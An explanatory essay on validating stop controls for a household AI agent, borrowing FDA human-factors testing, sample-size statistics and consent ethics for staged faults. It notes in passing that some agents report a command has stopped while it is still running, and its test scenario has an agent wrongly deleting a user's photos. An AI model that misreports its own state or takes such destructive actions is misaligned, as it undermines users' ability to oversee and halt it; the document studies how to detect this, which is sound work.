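An inspector can check a button's colour, position and latch without involving users, but finding out whether people can use it requires watching them try. Critics raised this point about the half-second rule for car ignitions, which came without any tests on drivers.

Makers of medical devices are used to such tests. In 2016 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes human-factors validation, which tests whether people can use a finished device safely. The manufacturer recruits people who represent the real users and watches them use the final design in realistic conditions, doing the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Afterwards, the testers ask participants what caused each error and near miss. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, so a pump for both nurses and patients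 would be tested with at least 15 of each.

Fifteen people are enough to expose most common faults. If a fault trips a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n users runs into it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A test with 15 users has a 79 percent chance of exposing a fault that affects one user in ten, but only a 14 percent chance of exposing one that affects one in a hundred.

A test with no failures in n trials therefore doesn't show that the control never fails. At 95 percent confidence, its failure rate could still be as high as the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05.

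| Users, none of whom fails | Chance of exposing a one-in-ten fault | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79% | 18% |
| 30 | 96% | 9.5% |
| 59 | 99.8% | 5% |
| 299 | Almost 100% | 1% |

If a company tests a stop control on 15 people and none fail, nearly one user in five could still fail to use it. To show that fewer than one in a hundred fail, the company would need 299 users in a row to succeed. If one failed, it would need to test 473 users in total, with no other failures.

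Such a strict test would also reject many good controls. If the true failure rate is 0.5 percent, half the permitted limit, the chance that all 299 users succeed is only 22 percent (0.995²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.22). Even a control that fails one user in a thousand would pass only about 74 percent of the time. It makes more sense to use small tests to find and fix faults, and to save the large one for controls whose failure could kill someone.

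### A test for a household agent

A validation test of a household agent has to recreate the conditions in which people miss faults. The fault has to surprise the user, unlike the faults in the experiments with robot arms. The user should also be busy with something else and have no computer within reach.

Suppose a company recruits agent owners, other adults who live with them, and people over 65 who have never used an agent. They all spend two weeks giving the agent small jobs, which it does well, so they come to expect it to work. Each person then visits a test flat with only a phone and cooks a meal from a new recipe while the agent sorts a copy of their photo collection. At a random moment, the agent starts deleting an album of 600 good photos, one every second. A kitchen timer goes off and a few text messages arrive at about the same time, because Boeing's simulator test showed how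 misleading it can be to test a fault without other alarms.

For half of the participants, the agent does what they asked and moves the album to a folder with an odd name. Without this harmless version, the testers couldn't tell people who recognise a fault from people who stop anything unfamiliar. If 14 of 15 people stop the faulty agent and 13 of 15 stop the harmless one, the control is easy to use but the display gives them very little help in recognising a fault. With 15 people for each of the two versions in each of three groups, the company needs 90 participants.

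| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Time to stop | From the first wrong deletion to the last, according to the storage system's own log |
| Missed stops | The share of people who let the agent delete the whole album |
| False stops | The share of people who stop the harmless agent |
| Knowledge afterwards | Each person says what is still running, and the testers compare the answer with the log |

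Testers must keep timing until the agent's last deletion, because some agents report that a command has stopped while it is still running. To test what users know after the stop, testers should also have the agent schedule a job for that evening before the fault begins. A user who says "everything is off" while that job is waiting has misunderstood the stop, even if she pressed the button within ten seconds.

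Average stopping times can hide the worst results because they leave out people who never stop the agent. Suppose nine of 15 people stop it after 40 seconds and the other six never do. The 15 people lose an average of 264 photos each. With another design, all 15 might take 90 seconds and lose 90 photos each. A company that compared only the times of successful stops would choose the first design, which loses almost three times as many photos.

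A screen recording would show how the participant spent the time before stopping the system. A participant who types "stop" in the chat has noticed the fault and decided to act, but has chosen a control that may not work. If the participant never looks at the phone, an alert is needed. Testers can also repeat the fault after telling the participant about it. The difference between the two response times roughly shows how much surprise and distraction slowed the participant, although practice will account for part of the difference.

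### Whether it is fair to surprise people

A staged fault can surprise each person only once, and only if they aren't told everything beforehand. Portnoff and colleagues similarly told people that a study of webcam lights was about everyday computer tasks. A staged fault is more upsetting than that, because the participant may believe for several minutes that family photos are disappearing.

The testers can still get honest consent by saying that some events in the study are staged, that the agent will work only on copies, and that they won't reveal in advance what will happen. This makes people somewhat more watchful, so the test will probably make the control look a little better than it is, but that is acceptable. If a participant becomes badly distressed, the testers should end the scene, explain it at once, and let the participant withdraw the recording. They should also explain that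 they were testing the design, since people tend to blame themselves when they can't get a machine to work.

Surprise can cause physical harm too. Yue ran to her computer, and a participant who runs with a pan of hot oil could get burned. The recipe should be for a cold dish that needs no sharp knife.

A company that wants 299 participants might prefer to run the test in people's homes, like a fire drill. Volunteers would agree to a staged fault at some point in the next month. They would have little reason to expect it on any one day, so it would still mostly surprise them. But the company couldn't see what they were doing, and a fault while someone was driving would be dangerous, so volunteers would need to choose safe hours beforehand. The company would also have to tell them clearly when the drill was over, or they might mistake the next real fault for another drill and let it run.

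Running such drills on customers who never agreed to them would be much harder to defend, even though a software update would make it easy. A customer who found out might reasonably stop believing the agent's warnings.

Children are the most difficult group to test, because a child may be the only person at home when an agent goes wrong, but can't properly consent to being deceived. It would be better to tell them that the agent is going to make a mistake and ask them to stop it. This will show whether they can find and work the control, but their times will be a best case because they're expecting the mistake.
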